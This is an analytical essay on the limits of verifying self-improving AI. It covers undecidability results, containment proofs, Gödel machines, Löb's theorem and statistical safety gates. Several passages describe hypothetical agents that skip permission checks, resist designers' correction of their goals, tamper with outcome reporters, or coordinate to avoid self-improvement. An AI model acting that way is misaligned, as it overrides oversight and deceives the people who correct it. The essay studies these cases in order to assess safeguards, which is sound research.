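His own example refutes the conclusion about programs known to be safe. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update rule produces a successor that never answers any input except 0. The successor is always unsafe, so the question is already settled for any program known to be safe. The general question is undecidable only because no algorithm can tell which programs were safe to begin with.

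A weaker version of his conclusion is true, because some update rules do create the difficulty. Suppose the successor runs a calculation that its safe predecessor describes, and deletes a file outside the project folder if the calculation ends. Knowing whether that successor is safe requires knowing whether the calculation ends. An engineer who wants a certificate would avoid such update rules.

The conclusion about systems that have stopped changing depends on a different mistake. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide the question for all programs, but an algorithm that certified a changing system at each stage would have to decide it only for the versions of that system. The proof wrongly equates these two tasks, which is why the dichotomy fails for the program that alternates between two harmless functions.

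Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another can't solve the problem. A supervisor good enough to check a general AI would have to be a general AI too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on. His proof assumes that every supervisor can modify itself. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be a short program that never changes, and it doesn't have to be as capable as the AI that finds them.

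In his discussion of engineering, he concedes that his theorem need not apply if designers restrict the update rule to a small, fixed set of transformations, although the system then loses some capacity to improve itself. This supports the claim that safety limits self-improvement, which is much weaker than what the title of his paper suggests.

### Machines that can run any program

The best-known argument of this type is about containing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines containment as a strategy that stops the machine from acting when its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it will harm people. The proof uses a wrapper like the one in the proof of Rice's theorem, in this case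 a program that simulates an arbitrary calculation and then does something harmful.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate every possible program on every possible input, and that at least one of its operations harms people. It concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. But a machine that can run any program won't necessarily run every program. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits into its memory, and its owner can still be sure of what happens when it adds two numbers. The paper's definition of containment also requires the strategy to foresee the harm, whereas a run-time monitor could block the harmful operation when the program reaches it.

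Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while designers have to study only the particular program they intend to run. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. They add that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. They don't claim that complex programs are easy to predict in practice, and they regard unintended consequences as a serious source of risk.

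Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this. They correctly explain in their glossary that the halting theorem doesn't make every program unpredictable. They also mention formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software has a given property, but say that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change couldn't work under such restrictions. This may well be the strongest part of their case, but it's a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't support. They add that even in the best case, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That doesn't follow for a particular machine with a proof that covers the relevant harm.

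Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues were more cautious about ordinary software in an earlier preprint of the same paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for all practical purposes, that these programs won't start a nuclear war. They say only that it's "not obvious" whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

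Public accounts of the result were less careful. The Max Planck Society wrote in its announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that no single algorithm can determine "whether an AI would produce harm to the world". The proof establishes this if "an AI" means every possible AI, but most readers will probably take it to mean whichever AI somebody builds. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) take a similar step in the introduction to their journal article, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They infer from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Expressiveness alone isn't enough for that. A programming language can be expressive enough for people to write undecidable programs in it, but most of the programs they actually write in it are ordinary.

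### Hard to check and hard to find

*The Alignment Trap* relies on a different difficulty, which remains even when every program halts. It shows how to turn any logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not" into an AI policy (a rule that assigns an output to each input) that is safe exactly when the formula is true in all cases. A fast method for verifying every policy would therefore let us check every formula quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. Trying all the cases for a formula with 100 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

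The argument assumes that the AI's architecture can represent any yes-or-no function on a given set of inputs, and that verification must handle the worst case. The paper defends the worst-case assumption because a capable system will search for situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to require that a policy be safe on its worst input. But the hardness result is about the policy that is hardest to verify, and designers don't have to build that one. If an AI proposes a successor that nobody can verify in reasonable time, the gate can reject it.

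The same paper claims that safe neural networks have measure zero, meaning that a network with randomly chosen parameters would have zero probability of being safe. The proof relies on the claim that a tiny change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe. This is true of networks at the edge of the safe region, but a network well inside it stays safe after a small enough change. In the paper's own simulation, which used 50,000 random policies of a simpler kind, 0.372 per cent, or about 186, had a hazard probability below the paper's threshold of one in 100. The paper presents this as support for its theorem, but if safe policies had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

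### Building only systems that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from the same theorem but draw a more hopeful lesson. They say that whether an AI system has a desired property is undecidable only for arbitrary systems, so designers should start with components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Designers can build infinitely many systems this way.

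Melo and colleagues care most about guaranteeing that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input has *L* bits, a computer could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs and pass each output to a "judge", a program that decides whether the output is acceptable for that input. Since this would take far too long for any realistic *L*, they suggest using the judge as a filter instead. It checks each output as the network produces it, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless default answer. As with the chess program's legal moves, the guarantee holds whatever happens inside the network. They admit that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that a system which always halts isn't necessarily aligned.

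Guaranteeing that a system stops is harder for agents, because they call a language model repeatedly in a loop, and the loop may not end even if each call does. The paper proposes a counter that forces the system into a final state after a certain number of steps. It also suggests penalizing the system for time, so that the penalty eventually outweighs any reward the system could still earn. The penalty only gives the system a reason to stop, while a counter that the system can't alter guarantees that it will.

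Melo and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that a halting guarantee makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if the inputs have a fixed size, as in the neural-network example, but not in general. A counterexample is a program that takes a number *n*, simulates another program for *n* steps, and outputs something harmful if the simulated program has halted by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs something harmful requires deciding whether the simulated program ever halts. To guarantee decidability, the size of the inputs must be limited as well as the running time.

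Gumbau Mezquita bases a different objection on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. He accepts that people can in principle check a system on one fixed, finite machine, although the worst cases would take an infeasible amount of computation. But a self-modifying system may turn into a different finite machine at the next step, so he says that the guarantee must cover every machine it could become, which no algorithm can provide in general.

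He is right that exhaustive checking is usually impractical, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, but the rest of his answer doesn't rule out the filter. Trakhtenbrot's theorem excludes a method that works for every statement about all finite structures, while the designer needs to prove only one statement, that every output of this system and its successors has passed the judge. If the present version has the filter and the counter, and every successor must keep them, then all later versions will have them too, however large the network becomes. This proof doesn't require checking all finite machines, but it does require that the judge always finishes and that no modification can remove or corrupt it. It offers no protection against harm that the judge fails to recognise.

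### Which claim the theorems prove

Of the three claims, these theorems establish the no-general-checker claim. If patches may be arbitrary programs and the true score depends on behaviour without any time limit, no automatic gate is both sound and complete. By Rice's theorem, the same is true of a gate that checks safety. The strict impossibility claim would require a proof that no safe self-improving system exists, and none of these papers contains one. The theorems give the cost claim a little support, because a sound gate must miss some improvements, but they don't show how many it misses or whether those improvements are worth having.

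Alfonseca and colleagues, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and Melo and colleagues, in *Scientific Reports*, reach nearly opposite conclusions from the same mathematics. Both journals are peer-reviewed, so peer review is not a reliable guide to which conclusions are justified. The other papers are preprints, *The Alignment Trap* from 2025 and those by Moser and colleagues and Gumbau Mezquita from 2026. Moser and colleagues provide a version of their three main theorems for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. That version omits the results on randomness and drift, but readers can check the drift example by hand. *The Alignment Trap* described its own Lean proofs as still in progress.

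The reply that a designer has to verify only the chosen program needs some adjustment for recursive self-improvement. The designer chooses the first version, but the system then proposes its own successors, which may be much stranger than anything a person would write. The gate can still accept only the patches it is able to evaluate. It then remains sound but is no longer complete, and the system has to find improvements that it can also justify. The fourth premise of the original argument is that the system would not keep finding good ones, and computability theory doesn't settle whether that is true.

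## Self-modification that waits for a proof

The strictest way to justify a change is to prove that it helps. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed the Gödel machine on this principle. It can rewrite all of its software, including the part that searches for rewrites. According to the second half of the original argument, such a machine should eventually run out of changes worth making.

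### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that the designers supply. The axioms describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself;
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only a set of probabilities;
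- the utility function *u*, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs, and usually gives the shortest ones the most time. These programs also propose replacements for the machine's software. The machine switches to a replacement when it has proved, for some moment *t* in the near future, that

*u*(switch at *t*) > *u*(do not switch at *t*).

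If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already includes every better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this, which states that whenever the machine adopts a rewrite, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. He therefore calls each such rewrite globally optimal.

The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, so it doesn't have to calculate either one exactly. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year lifetime proves that it will earn more reward if it spends ten years building faster hardware.

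The theorem is weaker than it sounds. It describes the rewrites the machine makes but doesn't guarantee that it will make any, so a machine that never finds a proof also satisfies it. Schmidhuber's stated assumptions are that *u* can be written as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, but the proof also needs the axioms to be true. For example, axioms that imply a certain lever always gives a reward can be consistent even if the real lever is broken. A machine with those axioms could prove that it should give up everything else and press the lever.

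The theorem also covers utility but not safety. Suppose the coding agent were a Gödel machine whose utility function counted only completed repairs. If it could prove that skipping the permission check would increase repairs, it would skip the check. The designers would have to include safety in the utility function or require a separate proof of safety.

The machine may replace even the requirement that later rewrites be proved, along with its proof searcher and utility function, as long as it first proves that the change is better by its old utility function. Schmidhuber expects most machines to keep searching for proofs, but he mentions dull environments in which a machine would do best to delete the searcher.

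### Hutter's search for faster programs

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, offers a simpler test of the strict impossibility claim. His algorithm starts with an exact specification of a task, such as a slow program that performs it correctly. For each input it divides its time among three jobs:

1. It spends 10 per cent going through all possible proofs. Whenever one shows that some program always gives the specified answer within a certain time bound, it adds that program to a list.
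2. It spends 10 per cent calculating the time bounds of the listed programs for the current input.
3. It spends 80 per cent running the program with the best bound so far. It stops when that program gives an answer.

Every answer is correct, because the algorithm runs only the original program and programs that it has proved equivalent. If *p* is any such program, *t*(*x*) its proven time bound for input *x*, and *t′*(*x*) the time needed to calculate that bound, the algorithm takes at most

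5 · *t*(*x*) + *d* · *t′*(*x*) + *c*

steps, where *c* and *d* depend on *p* but not on the input. Nobody has to know *p* in advance. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two tables of *n* × *n* numbers. The school method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and mathematicians know methods that need roughly *n*^2.81. If a provable method with about *n*² log *n* steps exists, then for large enough tables Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower, even if no human ever discovers that method.

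This shows that a system restricted to proven changes can find things its designers didn't have in mind. The algorithm can discover methods that would astonish them, and its answers will still match the specification. Making a program faster can also be a significant improvement. A program that finds the best possible bridge design by trying every design is easy to write but too slow to use, and a much faster equivalent would be a real invention.

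The algorithm doesn't quite refute the strict claim, though. Its three jobs never change, so it doesn't improve its own means of improvement. It also has little left to gain on any single task, since for large inputs it is already within a factor of five of every provable program whose time bound is quick to calculate. To improve without limit, it would need an endless supply of new tasks. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher, but nobody has proved that it will always find another rewrite.

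The constants make the algorithm useless in practice. They are

*d* = 40 · 2^(length of *p* + length of its time bound),

*c* = 40 · 2^(length of the proof + 1) · (a term that grows with the square of the proof's length),

with all lengths in bits. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, about as long as this sentence, *c* already exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. In Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, constants above 2⁵⁰⁰ are dismissed as meaningless within this universe. So Hutter's result is evidence about what is possible in principle, and it also suggests how high the cost of proof can be when a system looks for proofs by brute force.

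### Why a proof gate misses improvements

Moser and colleagues point out that if a system modifies itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement, it will miss infinitely many true improvements, because a program can list all the provable improvements but not all the true ones.

Listing the provable improvements is easy in principle. A program can go through every possible text in order of length, check whether each is a valid proof that some agent *q* is better than some agent *p*, and print (*p*, *q*) if so.

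No program can list exactly the true improvements. To see why, take the simple score from before, which is 1 if an agent finishes and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let *q* be an agent that outputs 1 at once. Then *q* improves on *p* exactly when *p* never outputs 1. If a program could list exactly the true improvements, we could run any *p* while watching the list. Either *p* would eventually output 1 or the pair (*p*, *q*) would eventually appear on the list. Either way we would learn whether *p* ever outputs 1, and a method that could do this for every *p* would solve the halting problem.

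So the two lists differ, and because the gate is sound, the difference consists of true improvements that have no proof. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were only finitely many, somebody could add them to the provable ones by hand and obtain the complete list that cannot exist.

Sound proof gates for safety have the same limitation. A program can list every agent that breaks the folder rule by running all agents on all inputs and noting which ones delete a file outside the folder. If another program could list every agent that obeys the rule, the two lists together would be enough to decide whether any given agent obeys it, which Rice's theorem rules out. Therefore, infinitely many safe agents cannot be proved safe.

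### Do the missed improvements matter?

A gate that misses one patch also misses every copy of that patch with an extra comment in the code, so missing infinitely many improvements is less serious than it sounds. In the example with the simple score, every missed improvement replaces an agent that runs forever. If the present agent instead finishes and outputs 0, anyone can prove that a patched agent is better by running it until it outputs 1.

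For the folder rule, the missed patches hardly matter. If a patch is safe but nobody can prove it, designers can add a guard that blocks every deletion outside the folder, and the guarded version is easy to prove safe. Because the original patch never attempts such a deletion, the guarded version behaves exactly like it except for the time the check takes. Designers can do this for any rule whose violations a guard can detect and stop in time. They can't do it for a rule such as "never mislead the user", or for the requirement that a patch be an improvement, because no guard can make a useless patch useful.

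The proof requirement probably blocks useful changes mainly for practical reasons, and rarely because of unprovable truths. As Schmidhuber notes, a machine with limited time and memory can't benefit from rewrites whose proofs are too long for it to find. Many of the changes engineers make also have no proof because nobody can write the axioms. To prove that a patch will help the coding agent fix more bugs, someone would have to describe the users, their software and their future mistakes in formulas.

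Schmidhuber isn't worried about rewrites that lack a proof, because he thinks humans couldn't do much with them either. But humans routinely adopt improvements they have tested and not proved. His machine can use test results too, because it can add the contents of its memory to a proof as established facts. Whether good results then prove that a rewrite has higher expected utility depends on the probabilities in the axioms, which the designers have to choose well. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this difficulty by relying on benchmark scores instead of proofs.

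### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A more specific problem appears when a system that relies on proofs wants to build another one. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves

"if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true",

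then *T* already proves *P*. One might expect *T* to prove the quoted sentence for every *P*, as a harmless statement of its own reliability. In fact it can do so only for those *P* that it proves anyway.

The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P* is true".

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". It can also verify that it proves *L*, so it proves *P*.
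2. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*".
3. By assumption, *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". Together with step 2, this gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".
4. That sentence is *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*.
5. *T* can verify this too, and with step 3 it follows that *T* proves *P*.

If *P* is a falsehood such as "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent *T* cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

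Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents. Suppose an agent acts only when *T* proves the action safe, and it considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*. The agent can't foresee the successor's actions, but it knows that *T* will have proved each of them safe. To conclude that they will be safe, it needs to infer "this action is safe" from "*T* proves that this action is safe" for actions it hasn't thought of yet. By the theorem, *T* proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent would have to check the successor's actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of building something more capable. So in general it can't prove that the successor is trustworthy, even if the successor reasons exactly as it does.

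This seems to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber says that any proof that a rewrite is useful automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. Such a proof would have to cover them, but that doesn't mean the machine can find one. He suggests, for instance, that it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is useful. But a faster searcher is better only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the machine can't rely on a general proof that its own proofs are correct.

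This obstacle doesn't arise in ordinary software verification, because the engineer doesn't have to trust the program's reasoning. An engineer can prove that a loop ends, for example, by showing that a counter falls with every pass. Designers could similarly demand successors whose code is easy to analyse. But the obstacle arises when they want to approve the millionth successor, built on principles that nobody understands yet, because they can know nothing about it in advance except that it, too, will accept only what it can prove.

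### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker formal system. Let *T*₀ be ordinary set theory, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added axiom that everything *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₅ can trust a successor that uses *T*₄. After five generations, the last successor uses *T*₀ and can't approve another that uses *T*₀. Designers could start with an enormous number, and even the last successor would have all of ordinary set theory, so in practice the loss might be small. Still, the axioms would get weaker with each generation.

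Parametric trust hides the countdown in a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms never specify. Under an added rule, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. If the successor acts only when it can prove that no harm will occur for κ steps, the agent can conclude that no harm will actually occur for κ − 1 steps after it hands over control. If the agent also proves that its own next step is harmless, it has a guarantee for κ steps. The successor can use the same argument in the same system, so no number visibly decreases from one agent to the next. But the guarantee covers an unspecified finite number of steps, and it suits goals of the form "nothing bad happens at any step" better than open-ended ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded their methods as only a partial solution and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors.

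Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses probabilities in place of proofs. The algorithm assigns them to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them over time. If the probabilities were prices in a betting market, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm also comes to trust its own later probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it already gives the statement about that probability now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm doesn't have to prove that its later probabilities are correct.

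However, the results hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The algorithm also deals with beliefs about mathematics, so a designer would need further arguments to show that a successor acts safely. And a high probability isn't a proof, so this approach doesn't offer provable safety in the strict sense.

Designers can also avoid the obstacle altogether by assuming what the agent can't prove, which is that everything *T* proves is true. Mathematicians make the same assumption whenever they use *T*, and the agent never has to prove it. Under this assumption, if the gate requires a proof in *T* that each patched agent obeys the folder rule and keeps the gate, the guarantee passes from version to version, as it does with the chess program's move generator. The proof for each patch doesn't have to rely on the successor's judgement,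 because it can refer directly to the guard that blocks deletions.

For this reason, Löb's theorem doesn't support the strict impossibility claim. Provable safety always depends on stated assumptions, and the reliability of *T* can be one of them. But the gate and its axioms stay fixed forever, so a successor that discovered better axioms couldn't use them to justify its patches. This is unlikely to be much of a restriction, since mathematicians do almost all their work within ordinary set theory.

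### Would a rational agent keep its goals?

The proof gate protects a property through an external check. A sufficiently rational agent might protect its own goals without such a check, since a future version with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent able to modify itself never does. At every step, the agent chooses an action and a successor, and judges both by its present utility function. Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, that the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, and that it changes itself only if the change is strictly better. The agent already chooses the best action in every situation, so no replacement can do better by its present utility function.

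*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the result depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Its example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum value of 1.

| Agent | Which utility function judges the future? | Whose behaviour does it predict? | What happens when it finds the bug? |
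|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present self's | It uses the command, because it expects maximum utility forever |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self's | It is indifferent, because it expects to go on playing as before |
| Realistic | The present one | Its modified self's | It leaves the command alone, because its modified self would stop trying to win |

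Everitt and colleagues prove that whichever optimal choice the realistic agent makes, every later version will act as well as the original, as judged by the original utility function. This is stronger than Hibbard's result, which assumes that the agent keeps its present program when two options are equally good. Without this assumption, Hibbard's proof shows only that one of the best available policies leaves the agent unchanged. That is true even of the ignorant agent, which might equally well choose to damage itself.

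These results are reassuring about goals but have little bearing on self-improvement, because both assume an agent that always finds the best action and so has nothing to gain from thinking better. A real agent might modify itself precisely because it is far from perfect. It also has to predict correctly what its modified self will do, and Löb's theorem and Vinge's Principle concern the difficulty of doing that for a more capable successor.

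Goal preservation can also make an agent less safe. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers intended it to learn better goals over time, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploration lowers its expected utility. Although the chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, the theorem doesn't rule out that it will tamper with the program that reports who won.

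### An AI with reason not to build a successor

If an AI can't be sure that its successor will share its goals, it may prefer not to build one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI able to build a more capable system whose goals it can't control would have the same reason to fear that system as people do. He adds that words such as "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

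An AI might try to solve the problem by training its successor on the same objective it was trained on. Salib argues that training often produces goals that differ from the training objective. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for using keys to open chests. There were more chests than keys during training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When researchers later gave it more keys than it could use, it still collected them all. Salib imagines an AI that was trained to make paper clips but came to value bending metal. It trains a better successor on the same objective, and the successor comes to value casting metal instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure and a rival.

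According to Salib, the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align a successor with its own goals. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest. If he is right, an AI would hold back from improving itself until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress would pause at around human level "if AIs have their way", and argues that AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race among themselves.

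One objection is that an AI doesn't need certainty to take a risk. Suppose it expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal on its own, 100 units if it builds a successor that shares the goal, and none if it builds one that doesn't. Even a 2 per cent chance that the successor shares the goal makes building it the better bet. Another objection is that the AI has less reason to hold back if its developers are going to replace it anyway, because it may prefer a successor that it helped to shape.

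The argument also applies mainly to systems with lasting goals of their own. An agent whose only goal is to finish today's task has no reason to consider its successor's goals. The system in Conitzer's trial built a language model simply because he asked, though that model was too weak to threaten anyone. Smaller changes, such as the coding agent's patch for finding files, may not put the agent's goals at risk. Salib considers faster hardware a limited and fairly low-risk kind of self-improvement, but warns that running much faster could still change a system's priorities.

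Even if Salib is right, the pause would protect people only for a while. An AI that learned to verify its successors would start improving itself again, and it would check them against its own goals. Salib's initial assessment is that the danger to humanity is highest when an AI learns to align its successors before anything makes it stop improving itself.

### Protecting part of the system from change

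*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2013) describes a more practical approach. The system can rewrite much of itself without proofs, but some parts cannot be changed. It starts from a small "seed" of code written by its designers, builds models of its environment and its own operation, adds components that prove useful and discards those that perform badly. A prototype learned to converse using speech and gestures by observing people.

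The designers set the system's top-level goals and constraints, and the system can never rewrite the part that manages its motivations. Nivel and colleagues explain that it might otherwise go beyond the limits its designers imposed. They call the result bounded autonomy. The system's mission and its limited computing power, time, memory and knowledge also bound its autonomy.

This design avoids both the search for proofs and Löb's obstacle, since the system doesn't have to prove anything about its successor before it changes. It can also adopt improvements that only seem to work, which a Gödel machine would have to reject. But, as with the chess program's gate, the designers still have to be sure that nothing else in the system can alter or bypass the protected part. The protected goals may also change in effect while their text stays the same. If a robot's fixed goal is to keep its user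 comfortable and it learns what comfort looks like, a bad model of comfort will make it pursue the wrong outcomes.

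## What testing can guarantee over many modifications

Most of the gates that people build test the modified system and accept it if the results are good enough, without requiring a proof. Any single test can be wrong, and a self-modifying system may take thousands of them. If a gate wrongly accepts one bad patch in 100, and a coding agent proposes 100 bad patches, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Designers can make the gate stricter, but it will then also reject more good patches. We can use statistics to work out how steep this trade-off is, and whether it gets worse over many rounds of modification.

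### Two sums

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens describes each round by two probabilities. Let *u*ₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the modification proposed in round *n* if that modification is unsafe, and let *s*ₙ be the probability that it accepts the modification if it is safe. His two conditions for a gate, which the first section gave in words, are then that

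- *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ + … is finite;
- *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + … is infinite.

If mistakes in different rounds are independent and no *u*ₙ equals 1, the first condition leaves some chance that the gate never accepts anything unsafe. The second condition excludes gates that end up rejecting everything. Both conditions can hold even if both rates shrink over time. For example, 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + … is finite and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, so a gate with these rates would satisfy both.

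The difficulty is that the two rates depend on each other. A gate measures some features *x* of a modification, such as a few statistics of the new weights or the results of a short test, and accepts the modification if *x* falls in some set *A*. Let *L*(*x*) be how many times more common those features are among safe modifications than among unsafe ones. Then *u* is the probability of *A* among unsafe modifications, and the same calculation with each *x* weighted by *L*(*x*) gives *s*.

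If *L*(*x*) is never more than 10, then *s* is at most 10 times *u* in every round. A finite sum for *u* then forces a finite sum for *s*, and no gate can meet both conditions. Usually *L*(*x*) has no upper limit, because some rare features are a very strong sign of safety. Scrivens covers this case with a standard tool called Hölder's inequality. For any number α greater than 1,

*s* ≤ *C* · *u*^β, where β = 1 − 1/α and *C* = (average of *L*(*x*)^α over unsafe modifications)^(1/α).

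The bound is useful only if *C* is finite, which requires safe and unsafe modifications to overlap in their features. If the designers let the risk shrink as *u*ₙ = 1/*n*², then β = 2/3 gives *s*ₙ ≤ *C*/*n*^(4/3), which has a finite sum. The expected number of safe modifications the gate accepts is therefore finite, however long it runs. The same is true of any schedule *u*ₙ = *c*/*n*^*p* with *p* above 1, as long as *C* stays finite for a β close enough to 1.

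### A worked example

Suppose the gate receives only one number for each modification. The numbers for safe and unsafe modifications follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages are one standard deviation apart (a "separation" of 1). With α = 3, the bound becomes *s* ≤ 2.72 · *u*^(2/3), so a gate that accepts 1 per cent of unsafe modifications can accept at most 12.6 per cent of safe ones.

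For bell curves we can also calculate the exact limit. The best possible gate accepts everything above a threshold, which gives

*s* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*u*) + 1),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. To accept only 1 per cent of unsafe modifications, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above their average. That is 1.33 above the average of the safe ones, and 9.24 per cent of safe modifications exceed it.

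Suppose the designers allow a total risk of 1 over *N* rounds, so *u*₁ + … + *u*_N = 1. Dividing this risk equally among the rounds is the best they can do, because each further bit of risk in the same round adds less acceptance than the last.

| Rounds | Unsafe modifications accepted per round | Limit on safe modifications accepted | A verifier that accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9.24 | 50 |
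| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 32.7 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 500,000 |

The last column is for a sound gate that accepts half of the safe modifications. Both counts assume that every round offers a safe modification, so the real numbers would be lower. A total risk of 1 is also permissive, because the gate would probably accept at least one unsafe modification if every round offered one. Lowering the total risk to 0.01 reduces the limit for 100 rounds from 9.24 to about 0.33.

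Scrivens calls his first theorem an impossibility result, but it depends on the schedule. If the risk shrinks more slowly, as 1/(*n* · (ln *n*)²), its sum is still finite. In the bell-curve example, *s*ₙ is then larger than *u*ₙ by a factor of roughly e^√(2 ln *n*), which eventually outgrows (ln *n*)², so the sum for safe modifications is infinite and the gate meets both conditions. Scrivens admits this exception but replies that power-law schedules cover all practically relevant cases. However, designers choose the schedule and can choose the slower one. The limit in the table still applies to every schedule with the same total risk. If its assumptions hold, it shows a severe trade-off rather than an impossibility.

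### A ball of safe parameters

Scrivens's proposed escape is a gate that only checks how far the new parameters are from a verified starting point. His main example is a simulated robot that must cross a plane without entering any of three circular obstacles. A small neural network with 240 parameters steers it. Engineers first simulate the starting network on a fixed list of journeys and measure the margin *m*, which is the closest the robot ever comes to an obstacle. They also need a Lipschitz constant *L*, a number such that moving the parameters by a distance *d* shifts the robot's path by at most *L* · *d*. If the gate accepts only parameters within a distance of

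*r* = *m*/*L*

from the start, the path shifts by less than *m* and can't reach an obstacle. These parameters form a ball around the start. The gate is sound for the listed journeys, provided that *L* is correct, and measuring a distance takes almost no time.

A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), compared this gate with 18 gates that learn from labelled examples to tell safe modifications from unsafe ones. All 18 failed Scrivens's two conditions. In a related run of 200 rounds, logistic regression reached a total of 60 for unsafe modifications and 77 for safe ones, so it barely distinguished the two. One gate that kept retraining rejected everything after round 42. The ball gate accepted all 500 modifications and made no mistakes.

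The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the modifications in the successful ball test were about 30 times smaller than those used to test the first learned gates. At the larger size, about 19 per cent of modifications were safe, and the ball gate accepted none. At the smaller size, all 500 modifications were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. A gate that ran the full simulation on every proposal also beat the ball gate at the larger size. It accepted no unsafe modifications and reached a total of 78 for safe ones, but took far more computing time.

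The learned gates also failed partly because their design kept the error rate roughly constant, which made their total risk grow without limit. In a test on artificial bell curves two standard deviations apart, the best learned gate accepted 86.4 per cent of safe modifications and 18.5 per cent of unsafe ones. Scrivens counts this as a failure because the total risk would still grow without limit if that error rate continued. A designer who wanted to meet the first condition would raise the threshold from round to round.

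### Accepted changes and capability gained

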